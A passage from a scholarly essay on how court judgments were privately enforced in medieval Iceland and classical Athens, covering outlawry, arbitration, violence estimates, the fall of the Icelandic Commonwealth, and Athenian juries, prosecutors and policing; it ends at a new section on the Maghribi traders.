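The penalties for helping an outlaw fit the theory less well. The formal model has no penalty for people who keep trading with a cheat, but under Icelandic law anyone who sheltered an outlaw could be banished. This suggests that lawmakers did not trust ordinary people to shun an outlaw just because the law required it.

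The public verdict removes one of Hadfield and Weingast's objections to such penalties, because a court had settled who was an outlaw. Their other objection still stands, because somebody needed a reason to act against the host. A transferable claim could provide that reason, but only if the host had property worth taking.

### Private power in the procedure

The same rules gave powerful men many ways to influence the result. Chieftains chose the judges, and a claimant needed supporters to deliver a summons safely. Grágás limited each party to ten companions at the hearing, but Gogłoza finds so many unpunished breaches of this limit in the sagas that he thinks people may have routinely ignored it. If a crowd disrupted a trial, the judges could ask the chieftains who had appointed them for three men to rope off the court, but those chieftains might be supporting one of the parties.

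The sagas also suggest that a court verdict was not the most common way to end a quarrel. Neff reports that the scholar Andreas Heusler counted 297 acts of vengeance, 104 arbitrations and 119 lawsuits in them. Violence stopped nine of the lawsuits, the parties settled 60, and the courts decided 50. Storytellers may have preferred killings to settlements, so the proportions are a poor guide to ordinary life. But even in the sagas, about half of the lawsuits ended in a settlement, and the strength of each side's supporters could affect the terms.

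Historians judge the powerful helpers differently. Byock holds that advocacy, in which an influential man took up another person's cause, often served the common good. Neff's study of 118 lawsuits set between 930 and 1030 also records chieftains who betrayed people who relied on them and helpers who profited unjustly from other people's cases. Neff concludes that men had a fairly high degree of legal equality when they went to court, but that practical obstacles severely reduced it.

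## How well Icelandic enforcement worked and why it ended

Nobody knows what share of Icelandic judgments the winners managed to carry out. No register of verdicts or fines survives from the Commonwealth, the period before Iceland accepted the Norwegian king's rule in 1262–64. The main evidence is a lawbook and a large body of sagas. Most attempts to judge how well enforcement worked therefore measure something else, such as killings or how quarrels ended.

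### What the lawbook and the sagas can show

The oldest surviving Icelandic text is a short history that Ari Thorgilsson wrote between 1122 and 1133, almost two hundred years after the first Althing. Antonsson points out in *Iceland from the Settlement to 1400 CE* that Ari described the laws and assemblies but not how men gained or kept power. Ari did not even refer directly to chieftaincies.

The family sagas, such as *Egil's Saga*, tell of quarrels set mostly between 930 and 1030. Gogłoza (2018), in *Przemoc w średniowiecznej Islandii*, a Polish article on violence in medieval Iceland, estimates that they were written down roughly 250 to 300 years after the events. Nobody can tell how much of an episode was passed down orally and how much a later writer made up. Gogłoza still trusts the sagas on the general workings of society, partly because they agree with the lawbook, Grágás, on the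 main points. They are therefore a reasonable guide to how a man might pursue an outlaw, but a poor one to how often he succeeded, because storytellers had little reason to write about a farmer who lost his case and paid the fine on time.

Grágás has a different weakness, since it sets out what the winner of a case was entitled to do but doesn't show what he actually did. According to Gogłoza, most researchers think its rules on private dealings broadly match the law in force between the late eleventh and early thirteenth centuries. Historians have more doubts about its orderly account of the chieftaincies. Grágás allows 39, not counting nine later ones with limited powers, but the family sagas name considerably more.

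The contemporary sagas, which cover the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, are much closer to the events. Most survive only in *Sturlunga saga*, a compilation that *Cultural Memory in the Icelandic Contemporary Sagas* (Korecká 2025) dates to the early fourteenth century. The Norwegian king already ruled Iceland by then, and the compiler presumably worked for leading families who wanted a past to be proud of. Sturla Thordarson, who probably wrote one of the compilation's main parts, belonged to one of the families fighting for power and also wrote a Norwegian king's biography. Much of the compilation concerns the struggles of the last few decades before royal rule, so the best evidence comes largely from a time when the old arrangements were breaking down.

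### Estimates of violence and living standards

David Friedman made the best-known estimate of violence in those last decades. He used a figure of about 350 deaths in battle or by execution between 1208 and 1260, or nearly seven a year. In a population of about 70,000, that is roughly 10 deaths a year per 100,000 people, close to the American murder rate when he was writing in the 1970s. Friedman reasoned that if this was Iceland at its worst, ordinary years must have been fairly safe. Kerekes and Williamson cite the comparison as evidence that the private legal system kept violence down.

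Both the death count and the population are uncertain. Gogłoza puts the population at 40,000 to 70,000, and the lower figure would raise the rate to about 17. Some estimates are as high as 100,000, which would lower it to about 7. The death count comes from narratives about the fights of important men, which probably left out many killings of servants and poor farmers.

Eisner's *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* cites an estimate by the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr of about 20 homicides per 100,000 people a year in medieval England. Friedman's figure for Iceland is lower, but it covers battles and executions, whereas Gurr estimated ordinary homicide. *Violence and Murder in Europe* also warns that medieval records are not good enough to measure such rates accurately.

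*Coercion, vengeance, feud and accommodation* (2012) provides better evidence about more normal times. It uses the contemporary sagas to estimate homicide rates and finds them comparable with those in rural areas elsewhere in medieval Europe. Late twelfth-century Iceland was probably less violent than a reader of the sagas would guess. Byock similarly complains in *Feuding in Viking Age Iceland's Great Village* (2010) that scholars have dwelt on bloodshed when Icelanders "only killed in moderation".

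These estimates make it hard to believe that Iceland was in chaos without a police force, but they don't show that people who won lawsuits could enforce their judgments. Killings might have been rare because offenders paid what they owed, or because victims who expected to lose a fight gave up their claims.

Geloso and Leeson, in *Are Anarcho-Capitalists Insane?*, compare living standards instead. Taller populations have usually eaten better as children, and Icelandic skeletons from the eleventh and twelfth centuries average 172 centimetres, while twelfth-century Norwegian skeletons average about 170. An Icelandic man around 1200 earned perhaps 48 grams of silver a year and an Englishman in the 1260s about 311, but many goods were much cheaper in Iceland. After paying his lord, the Englishman could buy less wool and dried fish than the Icelander, though more butter and cheese. Geloso and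 Leeson conclude that Icelanders do not seem to have been poorer than Europeans who had governments.

They admit that the data are crude, and one of their Icelandic samples has only six skeletons. They estimate the Icelandic wage by guessing how much cloth a woman could weave in a day, then adjusting for the gap between men's and women's pay in England. They deduct between a quarter and a half of the English wage for payments to lords, but nothing from the Icelandic wage for the rent that many farmers paid. Even if the comparison holds, a country can be no poorer than its neighbours for many reasons other than how it enforces judgments.

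### How quarrels ended

Court judgments settled few of the serious quarrels in the sagas. Jón Viðar Sigurðsson, in *The Role of Arbitration in the Settlement of Disputes in Iceland*, followed disputes from beginning to end in thirteen family and contemporary sagas and concluded that arbitration settled almost all the major ones. Chieftains acted as arbitrators in about three-quarters of the arbitrated cases, churchmen in a quarter and householders in a fifth. These shares add up to more than 100% because some cases had arbitrators from more than one group.

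Sigurðsson's figures on what ended quarrels seem to clash with Andreas Heusler's count of nearly three acts of vengeance in the sagas for every arbitration. The two may be compatible, since a quarrel could involve several killings before one arbitration ended it. Neither scholar could count the fines that ordinary farmers paid after a local court ruled against them.

Sigurðsson thinks the courts settled so little because winners had to enforce judgments themselves. A chieftain who won against an equally strong rival might be unable to enforce the judgment. Chieftains therefore used lawsuits mainly to put pressure on opponents, and the sagas mention more cases prepared for court than cases heard there.

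A long quarrel between two chieftains, Einar Thorgilsson and Sturla of Hvamm, shows how enforcement could fail. It began around 1157, when Sturla helped hide who had fathered a child with Einar's sister. The dispute went to court, and both men were sentenced to three years' banishment. Each then seized the other's property. A year later Einar was still in Iceland, and on his way to the Althing he looted Sturla's farm and set fire to it. A bishop's arbitration failed to satisfy Sturla, and the two sides fought a battle in 1171. The quarrel ended the next year, when both men accepted a ruling from the two most powerful chieftains in the country.

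The courts had declared both chieftains wrongdoers, but this did not settle the dispute for more than a decade. Because there was a verdict against each leader, the judgments gave neither man's followers a reason to abandon him. The final ruling was public, like the earlier ones, but the men who gave it were too strong to ignore.

Sigurðsson does not see this as typical. He thinks the parties generally accepted arbitration and most cases ended within weeks or months. The two sides shook hands on letting arbitrators decide, and they usually named an equal number each. The arbitrators weighed each side's injuries against the other's and awarded compensation for the difference. They tried to let both parties withdraw without losing honour, partly because they might one day face a ruling themselves. Rejecting the ruling would insult the chieftains who had given it, so a loser had a reason to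 comply even if his opponent was weak.

Mediators usually brought the two sides to a settlement. Byock and Miller stress the role of men of goodwill, but Sigurðsson doubts that mediators needed to be kind. A householder might be one chieftain's friend and another's relative. If the two fought, he could not help either without betraying the other, so he had a reason to make peace between them. These overlapping ties would have limited violence even in cases that never reached court.

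The sagas may make arbitration look more reliable than it was, just as they may make killing look more common. Korecká finds that the contemporary sagas repeatedly use the figure of the peaceful chieftain, who holds society together, and that their compilers wanted to present their ancestors' world as a functioning one.

### Who could count on help

A quick settlement could still be unfair, because the compensation could depend on how powerful a party's allies were and not only on the injury. Around 1180 Páll Sölvason's wife tried to gouge out one of Sturla's eyes and wounded him in the face. Páll let Sturla name his own compensation, and Sturla asked for the value of 240 cows. Páll then turned to Jón Loptsson, the most powerful chieftain in Iceland, who made Sturla reduce his demand to the value of 30 cows. Jón also gave Sturla gifts and offered to foster his son Snorri, the future writer.

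Kerekes and Williamson judge the system more favourably. They argue that competition restrained the chieftains, because farmers could leave one who ruled badly. They also think the courts were fairly impartial, since judges came from different regions and were assigned by lot. Sigurðsson agrees that chieftains needed followers, but concludes that this competition rewarded loyalty and strength more than fair judgment. A chieftain had to support a follower whether or not the follower was in the right, since refusing would alarm all the others.

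The farmer on the other side had a chieftain too, so if the two patrons were well matched, they might bargain their way to a tolerable result. This defense of the system does not cover people who were not householders, and a farmer in dispute with his own chieftain would have to find another one willing to take him on.

*Coercion, vengeance, feud and accommodation* finds clear signs of inequality in the family sagas. Farmers who killed someone faced flight, outlawry or death, while chieftains who started a killing might escape justice, though most were drawn into feuds. The contemporary sagas show less deadly revenge after ordinary killings. Gogłoza adds that only fairly wealthy people had the money and connections for a long feud, and that quarrels among the poor, or between rich and poor, were less bloody. This may have spared poor Icelanders much violence, but it may also mean that many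 of them could not press a claim.

Fines could be a heavy burden for people with little property. Gogłoza estimates that even the smallest fine, three marks, was worth three years' board and lodging for an adult.

### Why the Commonwealth ended

Private enforcement needed power to be fairly widely spread, as Friedman acknowledged, but over time the chieftaincies passed into fewer and fewer hands.

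| Date | Who held the chieftaincies |
|---|---|
| Before about 1050 | Holders of 36 to 39 chieftaincies, or of 50 to 60 (disputed) |
| Early 13th century | A handful of families held most of them |
| After 1220 | About seven chieftains |
| Late 1250s | Three men, all owing allegiance to the Norwegian king |

Historians call the violent final decades, from about 1220, the age of the Sturlungs, after one of the main families. In *The Age of the Sturlungs* (1986), Byock credits the scholar Einar Ólafur Sveinsson with shaping the modern view of it as a time of radical change. The popular description of the period as a civil war is probably an overstatement. Iceland Review (2016) reports that historians think so, and that they also doubt the earlier centuries were peaceful.

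Kerekes and Williamson blame the end of the Icelandic system on the tithe, a compulsory church tax adopted in 1096 or 1097, and deny that Iceland's institutions failed. Farmers above a certain level of wealth paid one per cent of their property each year. A quarter went to the bishop, a quarter to the poor, and half to the owner of the local church, often a powerful man, to maintain the building and its priests. Some landowners gave a whole farm to a saint, which freed it from the tithe, and kept running it. Ambitious chieftains could accumulate these church farms and their income.

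Antonsson doubts that this was the main cause, since churches also cost their owners money. He thinks it more likely that the tithe gave leading men new ways to extend their authority. Sigurðsson argues that the number of chieftaincies was falling from the middle of the eleventh century, decades before the tithe, and that the struggles of the thirteenth century sped up this trend. If so, the system had never been very stable, even before the tithe. But Sigurðsson's early figures come from the family sagas. Gunnar Karlsson, another historian of the chieftaincies, thought those sagas poor evidence for political change and defended the number of chieftaincies given in Grágás for most of the period.

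Ideas about power may also have mattered. In 1190 the Norwegian archbishop, whose province included Iceland, forbade chieftains to hold church offices. The historian Sverrir Jakobsson argues that this made leading families choose between the church and politics, and that those who chose politics pursued power more single-mindedly. They could present a larger domain as a virtue, because a Christian ruler had a duty to keep the peace in his lands. In *The Process of State-Formation in Medieval Iceland*, he writes that a monarch eventually came to seem the only guarantee of peace and stability.

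King Hákon of Norway used these rivalries to his advantage. From about 1220 he took leading Icelanders into his service as retainers, starting with Snorri Sturluson. His support strengthened them against their rivals, but in return they gradually had to hand over their chieftaincies to him. The king, or men he chose, also settled disputes between his retainers, and a retainer could ask for the king's verdict against an outsider. This first happened in 1242. Hákon was offering the chieftains a judge with the power to enforce his verdicts, which Icelandic courts had never had.

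Trade gave the chieftains another reason to submit to the king, and when they ceded their authority, they asked him to send trading ships. Durrenberger (1988) sees a contradiction in Icelandic society from the start, because it had a ruling class but no state to support it. Chieftains needed imported luxuries to maintain their position, and they eventually had to give up their chieftaincies to get them.

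On balance, the conditions that private enforcement needed had disappeared before Norway took over. A few families already held most chieftaincies when Hákon began to intervene, so he exploited their dominance but did not create it. Even if the tithe caused this concentration, a farmer with a claim against the local lord's man would have had few rival chieftains to turn to. Private ownership of chieftaincies, which Kerekes and Williamson admire because it let capable men rise, also let one family accumulate them.

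Norwegian pressure explains what replaced the old order better than it explains why that order ended. Historians have called the large domains of the 1250s "proto-states". Without King Hákon, one of their lords might have become Iceland's own ruler, or the fighting might have gone on. Even with royal backing, Hákon's retainers struggled to bring the country under his rule, because they quarrelled with one another and local farmers resisted.

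New lawbooks in 1271 and 1281 banned feuding and almost all private litigation. Royal officials prosecuted offenders and carried out sentences. Sigurðsson believes this brought peace, although Antonsson notes that some leading Icelanders still fought bloody quarrels in the fourteenth century. Chieftains who had defended their followers now had to prosecute them as the king's officials. When a bishop continued to arbitrate disputes, these officials objected because they were losing their share of the fines. In 1302, when the Icelanders renewed their agreement with the crown, they insisted that royal offices in Iceland go to the families that had held the chieftaincies.

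## Volunteer prosecutors and citizen juries in classical Athens

Unlike Icelandic chieftains, who chose judges from among their own followers, the Athenians of the fifth and fourth centuries BC chose judges by lot. Each trial had several hundred, which made it hard for a powerful man to fill a court with friends. Athens was a democracy of about 30,000 adult male citizens in a population of 250,000 to 300,000. It had no public prosecutor and no modern police force. Anyone who wanted a wrong punished normally had to bring the case and argue it in person, and the winner of a private lawsuit also had to collect the money.

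Carugati, Hadfield and Weingast (2015) apply the coordination model to the city in *Building Legal Order in Ancient Athens*. In a summary on OUPblog, they note that most theorists expect cooperation without a central enforcer only in small or homogeneous groups. Athens was not such a group. It governed a territory slightly smaller than Luxembourg and, by their account, stayed orderly and prosperous for most of the period from 508 to 322 BC. If private people did enforce its verdicts, private enforcement can work among strangers.

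### A lawsuit over a slave's debts

*On the Benefits and Costs of Legal Expertise*, a study of the Athenian courts by the economists Fleck and Hanssen (2011), gives a worked example in which an Athenian buys a slave for 500 drachmas. The seller has hidden the slave's debts, and the buyer has to pay another 1,000 drachmas to settle them. He sues the seller and wins 3,000 drachmas, twice his loss. By the paper's figures, that award equals five to ten years' income for a skilled worker.

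A private lawsuit began when the injured man delivered a summons. A magistrate then clarified what the dispute was about and set a date. According to Lanni's *Social Norms in the Ancient Athenian Courts* (2009), magistrates decided the smallest claims themselves. In the fourth century, larger private claims went first to a public arbitrator. Every citizen had to serve as one when he retired from military service. The arbitrator's decision did not bind the parties, so a dissatisfied litigant could still go to court.

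In court, the buyer and the seller each had a fixed time to speak. Either could pay someone to write his speech but had to deliver it himself. The presiding magistrate, another amateur chosen by lot, did not interrupt irrelevant remarks or explain the law to the jury. A litigant who wanted to rely on a law had to find the text, which the city displayed on stone, and bring a copy. He could sue his opponent's witnesses for false testimony, and a witness convicted three times lost his citizenship.

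The 401 jurors then voted in secret without discussing the case. The buyer needed 201 votes. The jury gave no reasons, neither side could appeal, and the trial ended within a day.

Fleck and Hanssen think the Athenians avoided legal experts on purpose. A professional judge might have understood a complicated contract better, but could also have used that knowledge to twist decisions for private gain. Amateur juries were still expensive. Each juror received three obols (half a drachma) a day, so 401 jurors cost about 200 drachmas a day. The city spent 20 to 40 talents a year on jury pay. One talent, or 6,000 drachmas, was ten to twenty years' income for a skilled worker.

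### Collecting the 3,000 drachmas

The court did not send anyone to collect the money. As Carugati, Hadfield and Weingast describe it, the buyer begins with self-help. If the seller does not pay, the buyer can go to his property and seize goods to cover the debt. He would be wise to bring friends or neighbours to help carry the goods and deter the seller from resisting. The verdict matters to these helpers because without it they would be committing robbery.

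If the seller drove them off, the buyer could sue him again, this time for obstruction. A seller who lost this second case also owed the city a sum equal to the original debt, so a judgment for 3,000 drachmas could cost him 6,000. Citizens who did not pay their debts to the city lost their civic rights, a penalty called *atimia*. They could not speak in the Assembly, the mass meeting that governed Athens, or sit on a jury.

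Defying the ban was dangerous. Harris, in *Who Enforced the Law in Classical Athens?*, cites the case of Pyrrhus, a man from a distinguished family who tried to serve on a jury while he owed money to the treasury. Someone denounced him to a magistrate, and he was tried and executed. If private force failed, the buyer could therefore turn the seller's private debt into a public one, which the city enforced with its own penalties.

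Even so, winners sometimes got nothing. The orator Demosthenes complained that he had never collected from Meidias, a rich enemy, even after winning his case and suing for obstruction. Lanni concludes that a verdict might mean little to a poor man without friends to help him collect what he was owed. Icelandic law let such a man transfer his claim to someone stronger, but an Athenian with a private claim had to pursue it himself.

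Athens also had outlawry, which historians have often confused with *atimia*, the loss of civic rights. The usual theory was that *atimia* began as outlawry and became milder over the centuries. Youni argues in *Outlawry in Classical Athens* that the sources do not support this and that the two penalties existed side by side. Courts imposed *atimia*, while outlawry relied on self-help by any citizen, much as it did in Iceland.

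### Cases that any citizen could bring

Only the victim, or the victim's family after a murder, could bring a private case. Any adult male citizen could bring a public case, and historians call the men who did so volunteer prosecutors. Public cases covered wrongs that the Athenians thought affected the whole community, such as draft-dodging and political corruption. They also covered some attacks on individuals, including false arrest and *hubris*, which roughly meant an assault combined with an insult. Penalties ranged from fines to exile and death.

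The city relied on volunteers partly because its officials had little reason to prosecute. Fleck and Hanssen point out that most officials held office for a single year and could not serve in the same post again. But volunteers usually had no financial reason to prosecute either, because the city kept the fine in most public cases. In Iceland, by contrast, a victim's claim was worth money, and the victim might be able to sell it.

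Many volunteers seem to have had a personal motive. In the surviving speeches, the prosecutor is usually the person most affected by the offence or an enemy of the accused. Others wanted to build a political reputation. Whether anyone prosecuted a draft-dodger could therefore depend more on whether he had an ambitious enemy than on how serious the offence was.

For some offences, the Athenians paid successful prosecutors a share of the proceeds. A man could earn such a share by recovering state property from someone wrongfully holding it, or by exposing an outsider posing as a citizen. These rewards gave strangers a reason to look for offences that had no individual victim, but they also made it profitable to accuse the innocent.

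### Controls on malicious accusers

A volunteer prosecutor who won less than a fifth of the jurors' votes was fined 1,000 drachmas and lost the right to bring public cases. Before a jury of 501, he needed only 101 votes to avoid the penalty, so the rule left room for reasonable accusations that failed. A prosecutor who started a public case and then dropped it also faced penalties.

The one-fifth rule probably discouraged some good cases as well as bad ones. A prosecutor who thought he had a one in ten chance of failing to win a fifth of the votes faced an average loss of 100 drachmas, and in most public cases he could win no money to offset this. The Athenians recognised the problem and lifted the penalty for various cases of official misconduct, where they were evidently more worried that nobody would prosecute.

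People who prosecuted for money or spite were known as sycophants, a word that did not yet mean "flatterer". Any citizen could bring a public case against one. The Assembly also heard complaints about sycophants once a year, up to three against citizens and up to three against resident foreigners.

Historians do not know how often the Athenians used these controls. Fleck and Hanssen note that systematic records of lawsuits have not survived and may never have existed. About a hundred courtroom speeches remain, but they rarely reveal who won. The best-known prosecutor who failed to win a fifth of the votes is the politician Aeschines, who had challenged a proposal to award Demosthenes a crown for public service. Speakers routinely insulted their opponents by calling them sycophants, so the use of the word is weak evidence of how many people were tried for it.

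A quarrel between Stephanus and Epaenetus suggests how accusations could be used to bargain. Stephanus lived with a woman named Neaera. He caught Epaenetus with her daughter and held him as a seducer, which the law allowed, then released him in return for a promise of 3,000 drachmas. Epaenetus then brought a public charge of wrongful imprisonment, arguing that the woman was not Stephanus's daughter and that the law on seduction did not cover prostitutes. Stephanus took fright and agreed to arbitration. Epaenetus withdrew the charge and paid 1,000 drachmas towards the daughter's dowry.

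An enemy of Stephanus told this story while prosecuting Neaera, so its details are doubtful. Harris uses it to show that a man who took the law into his own hands ran a real risk. It also shows that a public charge could be dropped as part of a private settlement. Harris adds that withdrawing a charge at that early stage was legal, so the penalty for dropping a case did not prevent such deals.

### Why a jury's verdict might be worth enforcing

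Carugati, Hadfield and Weingast argue that wide participation solved two problems of private enforcement by letting people who might help the buyer know what the court had decided and by giving them a reason to care.

Large open trials helped with the first problem by making verdicts common knowledge: everyone knew the result and knew that others knew it too. A jury of 401 contained more than one in every hundred adult male citizens. Trials were also popular entertainment, and the courts stood among the market stalls, where shoppers and others could watch. A neighbour who saw the buyer carrying off the seller's furniture could easily find out that a court had ruled for the buyer, and could expect other neighbours to find out too.

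The size of the jury also made its verdict a good guide to public opinion. If 55% of eligible jurors would side with the buyer after hearing both speeches, a randomly chosen panel of 11 would find for him about 63% of the time, and one of 401 about 98% of the time. The larger jury is less reliable when opinion is almost evenly divided. If only 52% would side with the buyer, it would find for him about 80% of the time.

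Carugati, Hadfield and Weingast stress that citizens had reason to help enforce the rules because they also helped make them and benefited from them. A citizen who expected to buy a slave or lend money some day had an interest in seeing verdicts respected. Jurors came from the same population as the people who might help enforce a verdict, so verdicts were also likely to fit those people's idea of fair dealing.

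The jury was not a perfect sample, though. Jurors had to be over thirty and to put their names forward at the start of the year. Their pay was about half a skilled worker's wage in the mid-fifth century and a quarter by the late fourth, so service would have appealed less to men who could earn more elsewhere.

There is a larger gap between knowing the verdict and acting on it. Collecting the debt might take only a few strong friends, so a citizen with no tie to the buyer could leave the work to them. The coordination model assumes that no one is tempted to do this. Lanni's remark about poor litigants and Demosthenes' trouble with Meidias suggest that a winner depended on people who already had a reason to help him. Common knowledge explains more convincingly why bystanders did not interfere than why strangers would have joined in.

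### Courts that judged a man's whole life

Lanni offers a different explanation of how the courts kept order. A litigant could bring up almost anything about his opponent, and speakers regularly discussed how the other man treated his parents, whether he had served in the army, how honest he was in business and how much he drank. One speaker, prosecuting Aristogeiton for being in debt to the state, alleged that Aristogeiton had abused his mother, sold his sister into slavery and once been shunned by a vote of his fellow prisoners.

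Wronging people who could not sue was still risky, because a later opponent in court could raise the offence. A rich man might hit a poor neighbour and hear nothing more about it for years. Somebody who then sued him over an inheritance could find the neighbour and tell the jury what had happened. Litigants therefore had an incentive to investigate offences that no volunteer had prosecuted. Demosthenes asked a jury to punish Meidias for wrongs to many people who had lacked the money, speaking ability or courage to take him to court.

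The threat worked only if a man expected to face such an examination one day, and Lanni estimates that many did. The courts sat for about 200 days a year. If they heard ten cases a day, a quarter of their capacity, about 4,000 litigants appeared each year, though some would have appeared more than once. Citizens also faced questions about their character when they registered as adults and when they entered or left public office, which most did at some point in their lives.

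A few litigants admitted that they had served the city with future trials in mind. One listed the warships he had paid for and the battles he had fought in, and said he had spent more than the city required so that jurors would think well of him if he ever got into trouble. Litigants did not say they had been kind to their relatives for the same reason, but admitting it would have made the kindness less impressive to jurors.

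Allegations made in court could also have consequences outside it. A farmer's neighbours might hear that he had cheated a business partner in the city and stop lending him tools or money. The courts thus supplied information for private sanctions, as the coordination model requires, but they did so through the speeches as well as the verdict, so even a litigant who won might leave with a worse reputation.

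According to Lanni, the arguments were predictable but the verdicts were not. Athenians knew that cowardice would count against a man, but could not be sure how a jury would weigh it against a strong legal case. A verdict might also leave people unsure what to condemn. The jury that convicted Socrates may have been rejecting how he defended himself as much as anything he had done. This is a difficulty for Carugati, Hadfield and Weingast, because people can learn from a verdict which acts are wrongful only if they can tell which act it condemned.

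The system Lanni describes also weakened the law in one respect, because a generous and popular man might escape punishment for a clear offence. Lanni acknowledges this and doubts that anyone can measure whether the gain in obedience outweighed the loss. No one can prove that fear of the courts made Athenians behave well, either, since gossip and upbringing may explain much of their good behaviour.

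Athens seems to have been fairly peaceful. The historian Gabriel Herman points out that citizens walked to the city and the port without weapons. David Cohen describes a more violent society of feuding rivals, but even he thinks Athenians mostly pursued their quarrels through politics and lawsuits rather than by killing one another.

### Did Athens have police?

Virginia Hunter's *Policing Athens* (1994) is the main source for the view that private citizens did most of the policing. According to Hunter, they investigated offences, caught wrongdoers and took them to court, often without involving any official. Harris rejects this view and argues that Hunter's examples do not support it.

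| Speech | What happened | Harris's objection |
|---|---|---|
| *Against Simon* | Two rivals for a young man, and their friends, fight in the street | Nobody made an arrest or enforced any law |
| *Against Pancleon* | Nicomedes seizes Pancleon, who he says is his slave | A master was recovering his property |
| *Against Neaera* | Phrynion comes to Stephanus's house with a group of young men to take Neaera away | Phrynion also claimed to own the captive |
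| *Against Evergus and Mnesibulus* | A warship's captain tries to recover naval equipment from Theophemus | The captain held an official post and was acting on a decree |

Harris is right about the first speech, since a street fight is not law enforcement. The two speeches about slavery are less clear cases. A man who seizes a runaway slave is using private force to secure a legal right. But when Phrynion came to take Neaera, Stephanus formally asserted that she was free, which put Phrynion's right to her in dispute.

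The captain's case shows how hard it is to separate citizens from officials in Athens. He was carrying out a decree of the Council, a body of 500 citizens that prepared the Assembly's business, and he took a public slave with him. But he was not a professional, because wealthy Athenians had to take turns paying for a warship for a year. In Harris's view, the captaincy that came with this duty made him a magistrate.

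Harris's positive evidence is stronger. Athenian laws and decrees gave many enforcement duties to officials:

- A public slave tested coins in the market under a law of 375/4 BC. He cut counterfeits in two, and officials presumably confiscated the goods of merchants who refused coins that he had approved.
- Ten city controllers kept building work off public roads and limited the fees of hired musicians.
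- Ten market officials supervised buying and selling, and another ten checked weights and measures.
- As many as 35 grain officials made sure that bakers did not charge far more for bread than the price of flour justified.
- A senior magistrate protected orphans and pregnant widows, and could fine people who wronged them.

Public slaves accompanied many officials and could use force on their orders. In the comedies of Aristophanes, archers from Scythia, north of the Black Sea, arrest people who disrupt public business. Comedy is unreliable evidence on its own, but Demosthenes also mentions attendants who enforced an official's commands. Harris concludes that the Athenians did have policing, carried out by the officials who ran public business rather than by a separate force.

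The Areopagus, a council of former magistrates, could investigate crimes without waiting for a volunteer. When Harpalus, the runaway treasurer of Alexander the Great, arrived in Athens with a fortune and half of it went missing, the Areopagus spent six months finding out who had taken bribes. The Assembly then appointed ten men to prosecute the accused, who included Demosthenes.

Private citizens had limited powers of arrest. Harris finds that they could seize thieves, people who robbed others of their clothes and people who enslaved the free, and only when the guilt was obvious. A man who wanted to search a house for stolen goods had to enter naked so that he could not plant anything. Demosthenes once dragged a suspected spy named Antiphon out of a private house and brought him before the Assembly, which released him because no decree had authorised the entry. The Areopagus then investigated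 the case itself and had Antiphon arrested, tortured and executed.

In a note to the 2009 article, Lanni replies that the inscriptions do show officials with some enforcement powers, but mostly over sacred places or to protect particular people the city wished to honour. This reply does not address the laws on coins, grain and measures. In *Law and Order in Ancient Athens* (2016), Lanni still maintains that the city had almost no formal means of making people obey the law.

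Harris's evidence also has a gap that directly affects the worked example. He had not discussed how winners collected judgments in private cases, as the historians Gerhard Thür and Lene Rubinstein pointed out when he presented his paper. Harris accepted that creditors could use force against people who failed to pay, but suggested that officials might have helped. In one of Aristophanes' plays, a debtor seems to expect the head of his village to collect what he owes to private lenders.

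Officials kept order in the markets and streets and could act against serious crimes, so on balance it is misleading to call Athens a city without police. Private initiative mattered more in starting lawsuits and collecting private debts. Even there, the city's power to punish public debtors strengthened the position of the litigant who won.

### Did juries follow the written law?

Harris also disputes Lanni's picture of the courts. In *The Rule of Law in Athenian Democracy*, Harris (2006) calls the rule of law one of the city's most important values and draws on the jurors' oath to judge according to the laws. He also stresses the written accusation, or plaint, which in his view required the jury to decide only whether the defendant had broken a particular law.

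Each side can explain some of the evidence. Lanni notes that some speakers never mentioned the law they were suing under, and that Athenian laws rarely defined the offences they prohibited. In the dispute over Demosthenes' crown, Aeschines discussed the law at length and lost heavily, while Demosthenes dealt with the legal points briefly and spent most of his speech on other matters. Harris answers that litigants cited earlier decisions, which the courts appear to have followed, and that the Athenians applied the law on crowns consistently.

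Jurors gave no reasons for their verdicts, so the speeches show only what litigants hoped would persuade them. Still, if Harris is right, a verdict showed onlookers that a named person had broken a named law, which is close to what the coordination model of private enforcement requires. His account of the juries therefore supports Carugati, Hadfield and Weingast's argument, although his account of the officials undermines their premise.

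Harris's review *Law and Economic Growth in Ancient Athens* (2022) criticises Carugati's 2019 book *Creating a Constitution*, which denies that Athens had an effective state. Harris says Carugati follows Hunter "uncritically" and so leaves out the officials who supervised markets, streets, grain and measures. He also objects that the book explains how juries reached decisions by using an imaginary case about granting land to foreigners, which he says could never have come before an Athenian court.

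Harris and Carugati both reject Lanni's view that jurors improvised a verdict for each case. Carugati argues that jurors combined the statutes with their sense of what the average citizen would consider wrong. Harris asks how they could have known what the average citizen thought. Choosing jurors by lot offers a partial answer, because jurors who voted according to their own views would together produce something close to the average opinion. But this does not meet Harris's other objection, that Carugati's book ignores the plaint and the earlier decisions from which jurors knew what to look for.

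Omitting these officials is also a problem for the 2015 paper, which credits decentralised enforcement with helping Athens prosper. A merchant who trusted Athenian coins and measures was partly trusting the officials who checked them. Athens may have grown rich because its verdicts were worth enforcing, because its markets were well policed, or for reasons that had little to do with law. Its prosperity alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

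### Who could not judge or sue

Only adult male citizens could sit on a jury, which excluded roughly nine-tenths of the population. Women needed a male guardian to act for them in court. With a few exceptions, slaves could neither sue nor defend themselves, and their owners handled disputes involving them. Foreigners had more access, especially in commercial cases, and Harris cites evidence that they were already using the courts in the fifth century.

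The law could help a wrongly enslaved free person if others intervened. The Athenians executed a miller named Menon for keeping a free boy at work in his mill, and another man for putting a free girl from Olynthus in a brothel. But under market regulations, a free man probably paid a fine for some offences, while a slave received fifty lashes for the same offences.

Poor citizens could sue and sit on juries, but a rich opponent could hire a better speechwriter, was likely to speak better, and could point to more gifts to the city. Lanni still thinks ordinary Athenians went to court fairly often, because the rich were too few to account for the number of cases.

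Carugati, Hadfield and Weingast argue from the Athenian case that everyone who enforces the rules should benefit from them, though this may not help people who take no part in enforcement. In their worked example, the law compensates a buyer for a bad bargain but does nothing for the slave he bought. They acknowledge that respect for traditional norms can conflict with modern human rights, and that poor communities may not be able to spare the time for enforcement. They also worry that private enforcement would be more dangerous among people with automatic weapons and car bombs.

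## The Maghribi traders' boycott as Greif described it

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants from the Muslim West (Muslim Spain, Sicily and North Africa west of Egypt). By the eleventh century they traded from Spain to Constantinople. They learned much of what they knew about one another's conduct from letters, whereas Icelanders and Athenians could hear verdicts in person, at an assembly or in a court beside the market. Avner Greif argued that the traders' letters allowed them to punish a dishonest agent together, even when they lived at opposite ends of the Mediterranean.

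### Selling goods through a distant agent

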